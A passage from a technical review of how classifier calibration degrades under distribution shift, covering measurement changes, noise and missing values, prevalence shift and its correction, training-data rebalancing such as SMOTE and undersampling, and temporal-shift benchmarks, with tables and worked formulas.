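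The researchers used the same patients for development and testing, changed the measurement of only one input at a time, and corrected for overfitting with 500 bootstrap samples. The resulting errors therefore come from the measurement and not from a different population. The table shows the calibration intercept, estimated with the slope fixed at 1, and the calibration slope. The last two columns show the results when the researchers swapped the two measurements.

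| Measurement in development → in use | Intercept | Slope | Intercept, reversed | Slope, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour: maximum diameter → mean diameter | 0.06 | 1.00 | −0.09 | 0.99 |
| Solid part of tumour: maximum → mean diameter | 0.13 | 1.03 | −0.16 | 0.94 |
| Solid part of tumour: diameter capped at 50 mm → uncapped | −0.44 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 1.08 |
| Blood-flow score: 1 to 4 → only 1 or 4 | −0.12 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
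| Number of cyst chambers: cut-off of 10 → 5 | −0.21 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Relatives with colorectal cancer: first and second degree → first only | 0.41 | 1.05 | −0.41 | 0.94 |
| Relatives with endometrial cancer: first and second degree → first only | 0.04 | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.99 |
| Pregnancy hormone: in blood → in urine | −0.70 | 0.50 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| Pregnancy hormone in blood: one test kit → another | 0.05 | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

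Thirteen of the 18 slopes stayed between 0.9 and 1.1, so the more common error was in the overall level of risk. For example, leaving out second-degree relatives with colorectal cancer made patients' family histories look less serious and their predicted risks too low. The intercept of 0.41 means the odds should have been about 1.5 times as high. Some changes, such as using a tumour's mean diameter instead of its maximum, did almost no harm.

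The most extreme slopes, 0.50 and 1.67, come from the switch between blood and urine tests in the 75 pregnant women. Both are very uncertain, largely because the sample is small. The first has a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.91, and the second has one of 0.83 to 3.47, which includes the ideal value of 1.

The experiment that left out the cap is better evidence of a large effect because it uses data from the 5,914 women. The model was trained on diameters capped at 50 mm. If someone enters 120 mm, logistic regression raises the log-odds by the same amount for each of the extra 70 mm as it does for each millimetre below the cap, so predictions become too high and too extreme. The AUC fell by less than 0.01, so anyone monitoring only discrimination would have seen almost no change.

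Tree-based models would be immune to this mistake, because their predictions stay constant beyond the training range. That would not protect them against a switch from blood to urine tests, which changes values within that range.

Most of the alternative measurements were nearly as informative as the ones they replaced. When Luijken and colleagues used the alternative in both development and testing, the AUC changed by no more than 0.01 in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, which used urine tests, it fell from 0.90 to 0.81. The calibration errors therefore came mainly from using different measurements in development and testing. Penalising large weights during training did not prevent these errors.

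#### How the error grows with noise

*Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* uses simulations to show how calibration changes as noise increases step by step, which the real examples do not show. In the simplest simulations, a logistic regression model has a single input with a standard deviation of 1, measured with noise whose standard deviation is 0.5, 1 or 2. The researchers developed each model on 2,000 cases and tested it on another 2,000, repeating the test 10,000 times.

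When the noise was greater when the model was used than when it was developed, the calibration slope averaged 0.38 across three combinations of noise levels, and the AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.66. The three slopes, calculated separately with a standard approximation, average 0.39, close to the published figure.

| Noise in development | Noise in use | Calculated slope | How often 90% predictions come true |
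|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 | 78% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.22 | 62% |

Calibration also suffered when measurements were less noisy in use than in development. The calibration slope averaged 3.1, so predictions were not nearly extreme enough. Yet the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.75, and the Brier score improved slightly, from 0.230 to 0.220. A hospital that bought a better instrument could therefore see its AUC and Brier score improve while its predicted risks became badly calibrated. When the noise was the same in development and use, the slope was 1 despite the measurement error, as expected from the attenuation formula.

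A constant error of 0.25 in the input left the slope almost unchanged, but it moved the intercept to −0.22 in the simulations where the input was measured with more noise in use than in training. Simulated models with two inputs performed better when the measurement of only one input changed than when both changed. The slopes from single-input models are therefore closer to a worst case than to the effect of one noisy input on a model with dozens of inputs.

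### Noise and missing values in other classifiers

Few published experiments report how adding noise or deleting values affects the calibration of random forests, support vector machines or boosted trees. Robustness tests more often report discrimination. *FlagGAM* (2026), which introduces a rule-based classifier, includes a typical test on three datasets covering heart disease, income and bank marketing. The researchers trained the models on clean data, then either deleted 25% or 50% of the test values or added noise, with half the input's standard deviation, to the same shares of the numerical values. The table shows the average fall in AUC.

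| Classifier | 25% missing | 50% missing | 25% noisy | 50% noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.039 | 0.093 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| Random forest | 0.050 | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.055 |
| XGBoost | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.036 |

The forest lost the most discrimination in every column, but it started with a higher AUC than logistic regression, and the two ranked cases about equally well when half the values were missing. XGBoost lost the least or tied for the least. Part of its advantage with missing values may come from its built-in handling of them, whereas models that need complete inputs had the gaps filled with the training median or the most common category.

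These figures cannot be converted into calibration errors, because the same fall in AUC can accompany predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Noise tends to make them too extreme. Filling in missing values can do the opposite. Suppose logistic regression uses two equally informative inputs with a correlation of ρ within each class. If the classes are balanced and the inputs normally distributed, replacing a missing second input with its average gives a calibration slope of

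1 + ρ

The model had split the weight between two overlapping inputs, so the remaining one should get more weight on its own. With a correlation of 0.5, the calibration slope is 1.5, and a prediction of 75% should be 84%. If the inputs are uncorrelated within each class, the slope stays at 1 even though the AUC falls.

Missing values are especially hard to handle when the pattern of measurement is also an input. Models built from electronic health records may use the timing of laboratory tests, which varies between clinicians and regions (*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*). In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) tested how much this matters with two models that predicted deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. One used patients' measurements and their trends, and the other also used when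 and how often staff had taken the measurements.

Pike trained both models on complete records from a database of more than 200 hospitals and then deleted measurements from the records of other hospitals in the database.

| Test records | Log loss of the model with timing, minus that of the model without |
|---|---|
| Complete | −0.004 |
| Half of measurements kept | −0.001 |
| A quarter kept | +0.005 |
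| Final 12 hours deleted | +0.018 |

The timing information helped when records were complete but did harm when only a quarter of the measurements remained, and deleting the last 12 hours was even worse. If staff test patients more often when worried about them, deleting tests may make a patient look more stable than they are.

Part of the harm was miscalibration. Pike recalibrated both models with a new slope and intercept, fitted to records with the same deletions. This changes the probabilities but normally not the ranking of patients. The 0.005 disadvantage disappeared, and the 0.018 disadvantage fell to 0.008. Pike reports calibration slopes only for complete records. The paper's methods section also does not name the algorithm behind these figures, so they cannot be attributed to a particular standard classifier.

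### Artificial corruption and natural change

Researchers have measured calibration under distortion for longer in image classifiers. An influential 2019 study by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues, *Can you trust your model's uncertainty?*, compared many ways of estimating uncertainty in neural networks on shifted data, including corrupted images. According to Petej, its main lesson is that models with reliable probabilities on familiar data often lose that reliability after a shift. Artificially corrupted versions of two image collections, CIFAR and ImageNet, later became the usual tests for new calibration methods.

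In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues tested how such methods perform when images change for ordinary reasons. They trained 420 neural networks on eight tasks. In one task, mammograms came from different scanners, and in another, hospitals had stained tissue samples differently. These two changes are close to pure distortions. Other tasks combined a change of equipment with changes in the patients and in how common the disease was.

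The study shows whether methods that succeeded on artificially corrupted images kept their advantage. One of them, energy-based calibration, had achieved the best results on the corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet images. It gives each image its own temperature and uses some unrelated pictures of textures when fitting the recalibration function. Because the study did not corrupt any images itself, it cannot show whether a network's calibration error on blurred or noisy images predicts its error on images from a new scanner.

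Roschewitz and colleagues also used the same texture pictures with simpler methods. With these pictures, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based calibration on the natural shifts, and the methods no longer differed significantly. Density-aware calibration, another method designed for shift, adjusts the temperature according to how unusual the network's representation of an image is. It helped considerably with the mammograms, made little difference on several tasks and worsened calibration on the stained tissue when combined with some other methods.

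The corruption tests had therefore shown that the texture pictures were useful, but were a poor guide to which method was best. The pictures probably help because the researchers labelled each one as equally likely to belong to every class, which pushes the fitted temperature up and makes the network less confident about everything. Lower confidence is appropriate when a shift has reduced accuracy, but it can leave the network underconfident on unshifted images, where calibration did get worse on several tasks.

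The benefit also disappeared for ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. Ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single networks, but adding the texture pictures often made their calibration worse. Averaging already pulls predictions away from 0 and 1, so reducing confidence further may have made the ensembles underconfident. A random forest also averages many models, but its trees can all agree on an input far outside the training range, so the better calibration of network ensembles under shift may not extend to forests.

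Artificial distortions of tabular data can also mislead, because real measurement errors often depend on the patient. Pike notes that doctors decide when to measure partly based on a patient's condition, whereas an experimenter deletes values at random. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* simulates measurement errors that depend on whether the patient has the disease. When the noise variance doubled only for patients with the disease, the calibration slope fell to 0.55. When it halved for those patients, as might happen if doctors examined suspected cases more carefully, the slope rose to 1.29.

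## Experiments that change the class frequencies

"Class imbalance" often refers to either unequal class frequencies or a change in those frequencies, but only a change is a shift. If 2% of a bank's transactions are fraudulent in both the source and the target data, the classes are very unequal, but a classifier can still be perfectly calibrated. If fraud rises to 5% after training, the classifier's probabilities become too low. A developer can also create a shift by rebalancing the training data until half the transactions are fraudulent, when only 2% are fraudulent in the target data.

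Changing the class frequencies can change a classifier's precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Mullick, Datta and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Performance Indices for Imbalanced Data Classification*, kept a simple classifier fixed and removed positive cases from the test set. Its precision fell from 0.93 with equal numbers of positives and negatives to 0.59 with ten negatives per positive.

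### Text classifiers under random changes in frequency

Petej tested a single change, the removal of class 0. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) applied hundreds of random changes to the class frequencies in five collections of labelled English texts: two of requests to digital assistants (with 150 and 64 classes) and one each of financial news, social media posts and questions.

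For each change, the researchers drew a new set of class frequencies q and then the number of test texts from each class:

q ~ Dirichlet(α × L × π), counts ~ Multinomial(n, q)

Here L is the number of classes, π contains their training frequencies and n is the size of the test set. A Dirichlet distribution generates class shares that add up to 1 and equal the training frequencies on average. The shares vary more when α is smaller. About 60% of the financial news sentences are neutral. By the formula, that share has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points at α = 10, 25 points at α = 1 and 43 points at α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, many test sets consist almost entirely of one class.

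Iqbal and colleagues filled each test set by drawing texts with replacement from the required classes. This kept the distribution of texts within each class unchanged, so the label-shift assumption held by construction. Drawing with replacement leaves fewer distinct texts, and it raised the ECE by up to 0.014 even without a shift. They therefore measured the effect of each shift against a resampled control with the original class frequencies.

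The study's simplest system, and the one closest to the classifiers in this reference, is a logistic regression whose inputs are weighted counts of words and word pairs (TF-IDF). The researchers also tested DeBERTa-v3-large, a neural language model that they fine-tuned on each task, and several models that assign probabilities to a list of options without training on the task, including Jev, a commercial product. The table gives the top-label ECE of the logistic regression. The growth columns are averages over 200 random changes.

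| Texts (classes) | ECE, original test set | Growth at α = 1 | Growth at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant requests (150) | 0.015 | +0.001 | +0.011 |
| Home assistant requests (64) | 0.098 | +0.003 | +0.014 |
| Financial news (3) | 0.167 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Social media posts (3) | 0.069 | +0.008 | +0.033 |
| Questions (6) | 0.071 | +0.009 | +0.014 |

For the two collections of requests, every system chose from only 18 to 22 options that always included the correct class, which made the task easier than choosing from all classes.

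ECE grew only slightly even under the most extreme changes, by at most 0.010 for DeBERTa and 0.025 for Jev. Training on the task did not consistently limit this growth, because the logistic regression's ECE grew more than Jev's on two of the five collections.

#### Why the average growth is so small

These averages partly reflect the design of the experiment. Suppose a classifier gives every text the same confidence but is overconfident by 10 points on class A and by 30 points on class B. When the classes are equally common, its ECE is 0.20. The ECE falls to 0.14 if class A rises to 80% of the texts and rises to 0.26 if class B makes up 80% instead, so the average is still 0.20. Because the random frequencies are centred on the training frequencies, increases and decreases cancel for any classifier that is overconfident on every class. The average can grow only when a shift turns overconfidence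 into underconfidence, or the reverse, at some level of confidence. This may be why the logistic regression's ECE did not grow on the financial news, where it was already very large.

An average over 200 draws can understate the risk to someone using a classifier, who faces one particular change in class frequencies. Iqbal and colleagues also tested a rule that accepts only predictions above a fixed confidence, set so that the rule accepted 80% of the development texts. On the financial news at α = 1, the logistic regression's error rate among accepted predictions rose by an average of 0.1 percentage points. In the worst of the 200 draws, it rose by 17.7 points, which roughly doubled it.

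The large differences between draws also make comparisons between systems unreliable. In a test planned in advance with 50 sets of frequencies, Jev's ECE on the financial news grew by an average of 1.7 points more than DeBERTa's. Across 2,000 sets, the average difference was 0.4 points. The difference had a standard deviation of 5.4 points between sets, so its average over 50 sets has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

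Top-label ECE also detects this kind of error poorly. After label shift, a classifier's old probabilities can be corrected by multiplying those of each class by a constant factor and rescaling. Iqbal and colleagues simulated errors of this form for another purpose. They took correct probabilities for 150 classes, multiplied those of each class by a random factor, typically between about 0.6 and 1.6, and rescaled them. The top-label ECE rose only from 0.010 to 0.012. With three classes, it was 0.012 both before and after the change. The small increase in top-label ECE on the real texts is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities of individual classes remained correct.

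#### What the correction recovered

If the new frequencies are known, the odds correction gives the new probabilities. Iqbal and colleagues estimated the new frequencies from unlabelled target texts, using an expectation-maximisation (EM) procedure that Saerens and colleagues proposed together with the correction. The procedure starts with the training frequencies as its estimate, corrects every prediction using the current estimate, and takes the average corrected prediction as the next estimate. It repeats the last two steps until the estimate stops changing.

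The next table shows the logistic regression's ECE at α = 1. The last column uses the true new frequencies, which would be unknown in practice.

| Texts | Uncorrected | After EM | Corrected with true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant requests | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Home assistant requests | 0.102 | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Financial news | 0.168 | 0.151 | 0.138 |
| Social media posts | 0.082 | 0.062 | 0.057 |
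| Questions | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.074 |
| Average | 0.091 | 0.074 | 0.072 |

On average, EM did almost as well as a correction with the true frequencies, but both left most of the error. That error existed before the shift, and changing the class odds cannot remove it. Correcting the predictions with labelled source texts before applying EM reduced the average error to 0.039. On the home assistant requests, EM did better than the correction with the true frequencies, but it also lowered the ECE there by 2.5 points without any shift, so its advantage does not come from a better estimate of the frequencies.

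Jev and the other untrained systems have no training frequencies from which EM could start, so Iqbal and colleagues used each model's average prediction on unlabelled development texts. For Jev, this reduced the ECE in the planned tests by 2.7 points on the financial news and 1.8 points on the social media posts. In the 200-draw experiment on the financial news, starting from the average prediction lowered Jev's ECE from 0.107 to 0.089, while starting from the true class frequencies of the training data raised it to 0.172. Jev's predictions favoured some classes even without a shift, and EM treated this bias as a change in frequency when it started from the true frequencies. EM needs to start from the frequencies that the model's own probabilities imply, which can differ from the real ones if the model is poorly calibrated.

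### Rebalancing the training data

Developers rebalance training data because a classifier trained mostly on negatives tends to miss positives at the usual threshold of 50%. Random undersampling discards negatives until the classes are equal in size. Random oversampling duplicates positives. SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) creates new positives at random points on the lines between existing positives and their neighbours. Class weights make errors on positives count for more during training, without changing the data.

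In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) compared all four on five public datasets with between 1.9 and 70 negatives per positive. The classifiers were a random forest of 120 trees without a depth limit and scikit-learn's histogram gradient boosting with 200 rounds. Liu rebalanced only the training cases, tested on data with the original class frequencies using five-fold cross-validation, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The table gives the ECE for the positive class, averaged over both classifiers.

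| Dataset | Positives | Unchanged | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE | Class weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pima (diabetes) | 34.9% | 0.108 | 0.151 | 0.117 | 0.123 | 0.108 |
| credit-g (loans) | 30.0% | 0.093 | 0.181 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| phoneme (speech sounds) | 29.3% | 0.029 | 0.079 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| adult (income) | 23.9% | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.039 |
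| yeast_ml8 (genes) | 1.4% | 0.008 | 0.395 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Average | | 0.052 | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.058 |

Undersampling harmed calibration far more than SMOTE or oversampling did. Liu measures the effects with Cliff's δ, the chance that a random result with rebalancing has a higher ECE than a random result without it, minus the chance that it has a lower one. Cliff's δ was 0.77 for undersampling, 0.27 for SMOTE and 0.26 for oversampling.

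The AUC showed little sign of the worse calibration. It fell from 0.850 to 0.839 with undersampling and rose slightly with the other three methods. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positives found, improved with all four methods.

#### Small samples or wrong frequencies

Undersampling the yeast data leaves only about 54 training cases, because each training fold contains about 27 positives. Liu attributes the ECE of 0.395 mainly to this small sample. As a check, Liu trained a forest on a random sample of the same size with equal classes, and its ECE was 0.397. But that sample matches the undersampled data in both size and class balance, so the check nearly repeats undersampling and can't separate the effects of the two.

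The label-shift formula suggests that the wrong frequencies are enough to explain the result. A classifier that is calibrated on equal classes has an ECE of

(0.500 − 0.014) × (1 − D)

on the original yeast data, where D is again the difference between the mean predictions for positives and negatives. An ECE of 0.395 requires a D of 0.19, which is plausible for a weak classifier. A much larger balanced sample might raise D to 0.6, but the ECE would still be 0.19, compared with 0.008 without rebalancing. The small sample probably makes matters worse by weakening the classifier, but the inflated predictions come from the changed frequencies.

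The adult data point the same way. About 3,060 training cases remain after undersampling, which is enough to train a reasonable classifier, yet the ECE rises from 0.022 to 0.123. (Liu gives the number of training cases as about 18,700, more than the 8,000 rows in the dataset.)

#### Why oversampling did so little harm to these trees

Duplicating every positive 70 times changes the class odds as much as discarding 69 of every 70 negatives, so one might expect both to do equal harm. Because class weights had little effect, Liu concludes that the damage comes from altering the data, not from rebalancing itself. The tree settings are another possible explanation.

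In a tree without a depth limit, a leaf that holds a single positive returns a probability of 100%, and so does a leaf that holds 70 copies of it. Class weights don't change the prediction in such a leaf either. Oversampling and class weights both keep all the original negatives, so the forest still predicts negative across most of the input space. Undersampling removes negatives, which changes the predictions almost everywhere.

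Boosted trees behave similarly if trained long enough to fit individual cases. Liu varied the number of rounds from 10 to 500, although for a different purpose.

| Boosting rounds | ECE, unchanged data | ECE with SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.133 |
| 500 | 0.125 | 0.121 |

After ten rounds, the model's predictions were still close to their starting point, the event rate in the training data, which was 50% with SMOTE. After 500 rounds, SMOTE made almost no difference to calibration, but only because the model trained on unchanged data had become just as badly calibrated. The small average harm to calibration from SMOTE in the main experiment may therefore not apply to boosted models that stop early, which are usually better calibrated without SMOTE.

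Logistic regression cannot isolate duplicated cases. If the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs and the sample is large, oversampling positives from 10% to 50% raises every prediction's log-odds by 2.2, exactly as undersampling does. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), Ruben van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE with ordinary and penalised logistic regression, using simulations and data on ovarian tumours. All three methods made the models strongly overestimate risk, and none improved the AUC. Lowering the decision threshold of an uncorrected model produced a similar balance between missed cases and false alarms to these methods.

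A later simulation study by Alex Carriero and colleagues extended the comparison to support vector machines, random forests and XGBoost. In every scenario, models trained without rebalancing were calibrated as well as or better than models trained with it. Rebalancing again made the predicted risks too high, and recalibration did not always correct this. Together with Liu's results, these findings make rebalancing hard to justify for any of the four classifiers when probabilities are needed.

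#### Why the odds correction works for undersampling but not SMOTE

Random undersampling satisfies the assumption behind the odds correction. It discards negatives without regard to their inputs, so the remaining negatives have the same distribution as before and only the class odds change. If a developer keeps a fraction b of the negatives, the correct probability for a prediction p is

b × p / (b × p + 1 − p)

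For the yeast data, b is about 1/70, so a prediction of 50% becomes 1.4% and a prediction of 90% becomes 11%. Liu did not test this correction on the undersampled models but cites a 2015 study in which Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derived it. The correction restores the level of the risks but cannot recover the information in the discarded cases.

Liu tested the correction on boosted trees trained with SMOTE, but it failed. The average ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and the ECE on the adult data rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression on held-out cases lowered the average to 0.026.

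Liu hypothesises that SMOTE changes the distribution of inputs among positives as well as their number. A synthetic case between positives with readings of 2 and 4 can have a reading of 3 but never 1 or 5, so synthetic positives crowd towards the middle. If the two parents were drawn independently from the class, each input of the synthetic case would have two thirds of the original variance. The exact figure differs because SMOTE uses near neighbours, but SMOTE still changes the ratio between P(x | Y = 1) and P(x | Y = 0) by an amount that depends on x, so no single factor can correct it.

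The results for the trees suggest another reason. SMOTE had hardly inflated their predictions on the adult data, but the correction still divided all the odds by about 3.2, the ratio of negatives to positives in the original data. This would turn a correct prediction of 30% into 12%. Oversampling by duplication, which leaves the distribution within each class unchanged, could cause the same problem with fully grown trees, although Liu did not test this.

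Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021, compared with 0.052 for the models trained on unchanged data. Liu interprets this as repairing the damage from SMOTE. Much of the gain must come from correcting errors that SMOTE did not cause, since the boosted trees had an ECE of 0.082 without rebalancing. Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on unchanged data, so it is unclear whether SMOTE followed by Platt scaling has any advantage over Platt scaling alone.

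### How a wrong prevalence changes decisions

Suppose a developer trains a model on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, using the blood marker that is high in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The model predicts a risk of 90% after a high reading and 10% after a low one. In the clinic, only 5% of patients are ill, so the correct risks are 32% and 0.6%.

If missing a case is k times as harmful as treating a healthy patient, a doctor should treat when the risk of illness exceeds 1/(k + 1). Of 1,000 patients in the clinic, 50 are ill, 45 with a high reading and 5 with a low one. The other 950 are healthy, 95 with a high reading and 855 with a low one. In the table, one unit of harm is the harm of treating one healthy patient.

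| Harm of a missed case | Treat above | Decision with the model's risks | Harm | Decision with the correct risks | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Treat high readings | 100 | Treat no one | 50 |
| 4 | 20% | Treat high readings | 115 | Treat high readings | 115 |
| 19 | 5% | Treat everyone | 950 | Treat high readings | 190 |

With a threshold of 20%, errors of 58 and 9 points do no harm because both risks stay on the correct side of the threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the 9-point error causes 855 needless treatments and multiplies the total harm by five. Flores and colleagues point out more generally that a single fixed decision requires correct probabilities only around its threshold. If the prevalence may vary, the classifier must be calibrated over a wider range, because each prevalence puts a different group of patients at the threshold.

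### Rare positives without a shift

Leaving the classes unequal avoids the problems that rebalancing causes, and it creates few problems of its own when there are many training cases for each input variable. But when there are many input variables relative to the number of training cases, rare positives can harm a classifier's probabilities even if the source and target data have the same distribution.

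Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) analyse this problem for linear classifiers in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*. In their model, the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with the same variance but a different mean. The number of cases n and the number of inputs d grow together at a fixed ratio. The calibration results are for a support vector machine trained on classes that a weighted sum of the inputs can separate perfectly, which is likely when d is large relative to n.

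Such a classifier pushes every training case at least a fixed distance from the boundary, including cases it would misclassify if they were new. Moving a rare class takes little adjustment in total because it has few members, so its training cases are distorted the most. In one simulation with 10,000 cases, 4,000 inputs and 15% positives, more than half of the positives were exactly at the minimum distance. The same pattern appeared in real data on 953 cells with 2,000 inputs each, so it does not depend strictly on the inputs being normally distributed.

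Lyu and colleagues prove that the Brier score gets worse as positives become rarer, even though rarity alone makes a good score easier to achieve. For example, the score for always predicting the event rate improves from 0.25 at 50% positives to 0.09 at 10%. Calibration error also rose with rarity in their simulations, but they did not prove this result.

The proof and the simulations both assume that the developer has moved the boundary so that the two classes have equal error rates. This adjustment is itself a form of rebalancing, and it contributes to the calibration error. Lyu and colleagues turn the score s directly into a probability by treating it as a log-odds. From their formulas, the correct log-odds after the adjustment are

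2a × s + log(π / (1 − π))

where π is the share of positives and a measures how well the classifier separates the classes. The last term is zero for equal classes and −2.2 when 10% of cases are positive. A case on the boundary receives a prediction of 50%, but its correct probability is then only 10%, however many training cases there are. The simulated rise in calibration error therefore combines overfitting with the same error that undersampling causes.

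The Brier score result is clearer evidence of overfitting. When the error rates are equal, the Brier score in this model depends on the share of positives only through a. The value of a falls as positives become rarer, because the classifier learns the direction between the classes less accurately. Platt scaling has the two parameters needed to correct the log-odds in this formula, so fitting it on enough labelled cases from the same distribution would restore calibration, but restoring the lost discrimination would require more training cases or fewer inputs.

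## Tests on tabular datasets that changed over time

The experiments so far imposed a chosen change on a fixed dataset, but data collected over several years let researchers measure calibration under shifts that occurred on their own. Researchers train a classifier on data from the earlier periods, holding out some cases from those periods for testing. The increase in ECE from the held-out cases to later cases estimates how much calibration worsened over time.

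This comparison does not show which kind of shift caused the increase. In a recession, a bank may attract different applicants, more of its borrowers may default, and an applicant with a given income and debt may be riskier than before. These changes all affect the same ECE, and some of their effects may cancel out. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) describes change over time as a combination of covariate, label and concept shift.

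Cai and Ye also found that neural networks for tabular data performed better on later cases when developers chose validation cases at random from the earlier data than when they reserved the most recent ones. Reserving the most recent cases leaves a gap between the training data and the test period, so part of an apparent decline over time can come from the training procedure.

### What kinds of shift real tables contain

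Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, collected 15 prediction tasks in areas such as health, finance and education. They split the data by characteristics such as school, region or type of insurance, and never by date. The best tuned boosted trees lost between 1 and 34 percentage points of accuracy on the shifted data. The benchmark includes only tasks with a statistically significant change in accuracy, so these losses are not typical of all tabular data.

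Accuracy fell most where the class frequencies had changed most. Accuracy on unshifted data and the change in class frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on shifted data. The shifts may still not be pure label shifts, because the inputs within each class may have changed too. Gardner and colleagues tested methods for handling changed class frequencies, but these did not eliminate the losses in accuracy.

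In the other benchmark, WhyShift, Jiashuo Liu and colleagues studied five real datasets whose data vary by place and over time. They found that concept shift, a change in P(Y | X), was the most common type of shift. The two findings are compatible, because when the risk changes for similar cases, the overall event rate usually changes too.

Both benchmarks are built around accuracy, so their results do not show how much calibration changed.

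### Boosted trees on 18 datasets

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, measured calibration on eight synthetic and ten real datasets. They compared CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM with TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on millions of synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a whole training set as input and predicts new cases without further training. The paper also introduces a version of TabPFN pre-trained on synthetic datasets whose causal relationships change over time. The comparison did not include logistic regression, random forests or support vector machines.

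The table gives the ECE of each classifier when it is trained on all earlier periods, with the period number as an extra input.

| Classifier | Synthetic, same periods | Synthetic, later periods | Real, same periods | Real, later periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.037 | 0.297 | 0.122 | 0.161 |
| XGBoost | 0.075 | 0.253 | 0.141 | 0.147 |
| LightGBM | 0.056 | 0.281 | 0.123 | 0.133 |
| TabPFN, unmodified | 0.029 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.083 |
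| TabPFN, modified | 0.038 | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.062 |

On the synthetic data, the boosted trees' ECE rose by 0.18 to 0.26. On the real data, it rose by 0.04 for CatBoost and by 0.01 or less for the other two libraries. Without the period number, CatBoost's ECE on the real data rose from 0.125 to 0.172.

Even CatBoost's increase on the real data is uncertain. The 95% intervals for its two values nearly overlap, and they reflect only the variation between repeated training runs, not the choice of datasets or of the three dates at which Helli and colleagues split each one.

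#### Confidence that did not fall with accuracy

The accuracy figures help explain the large errors on the synthetic data. Top-label ECE is at least the gap between a classifier's mean confidence and its accuracy, so mean confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE. The paper does not specify which version of ECE it uses. If it is the top-label version, the synthetic results allow the following values for mean confidence.

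| Classifier | Accuracy, same periods | Accuracy, later periods | Highest possible mean confidence, later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.958 | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| XGBoost | 0.936 | 0.645 | 0.898 |
| LightGBM | 0.943 | 0.646 | 0.927 |
| TabPFN, unmodified | 0.963 | 0.658 | 0.822 |
| TabPFN, unmodified, no period number | 0.901 | 0.571 | 0.893 |

Helli and colleagues report that the baselines were often overconfident on later data. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, the actual mean confidence was close to the value in the last column. CatBoost would then have been about as confident on the later cases as on the earlier ones, although it was wrong about a third of the time.

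Unmodified TabPFN was less confident when given the period number. Its ECE on the later synthetic data was 0.164 with the period number and 0.322 without it. The boosted trees gained little or nothing from the period number. Trees treat every later period like the last one in their training data. Consistent with this, boosted trees trained on the last training period alone had an ECE on the later synthetic data within 0.01 of the values in the first table.

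#### Why the synthetic shifts look worse

In most of the synthetic datasets, the correct decision boundary keeps moving. In one, the two classes form interlocking half-moons that rotate 18 degrees each period. In another, a circle is divided into four slices with alternating labels, so a quarter turn reverses every label. A third dataset changes only the class frequencies, but takes one class from 95% of cases to 5%.

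The synthetic classes are also easy to separate before the shift, so the classifiers make very confident predictions, whose calibration degrades most when labels change. Under the label-flip formula, flipping 30% of labels would give a calibrated classifier a calibration error of 28 points if it were always 96% confident and 18 points if it were always 80% confident. The boosted trees were right about 95% of the time on held-out synthetic cases but only about 80% of the time on real ones, so the same change in labels would have increased their calibration error less on the real data.

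Not all of the real datasets measure change over calendar time. The "periods" in the heart disease data are four-year bands of patients' ages, and those in the house price data are the years in which the houses were built. A classifier trained on younger patients and tested on older ones faces a difficult shift, but the passage of time didn't cause it.

#### Why the real increase may be understated

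The starting error on the real data is probably inflated by chance because the test sets were small. Each training portion contained 30% to 80% of a dataset, and Helli and colleagues held out only a tenth of that portion for testing. For the heart disease data, which cover 303 patients, that leaves 9 to 24 test cases. Most of the other real datasets have 500 to 1,500 rows. Even with 100 test cases, sampling noise alone can produce an ECE of about 0.10.

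The later periods contain at least 2.5 times as many cases as the held-out sample, so chance inflates their ECE less. Averaging over several splits does not remove this difference, because the inflation affects every split. The synthetic test sets are also small, but chance inflates ECE less when most predictions are close to 0 or 1 and nearly all are right.

The results for classifiers trained only on the most recent of the earlier periods support this explanation. Their held-out cases probably came from that period alone, which would make the sample even smaller. On the real data, XGBoost's starting ECE was 0.212 when it trained on that period and 0.141 when it trained on all the earlier periods. Its ECE on later data was almost the same in both settings (0.154 and 0.147, respectively). If the smaller training set had raised the starting ECE, it should have raised the later ECE too. Taken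 literally, the drop from 0.212 to 0.154 would mean that the shift improved XGBoost's calibration.

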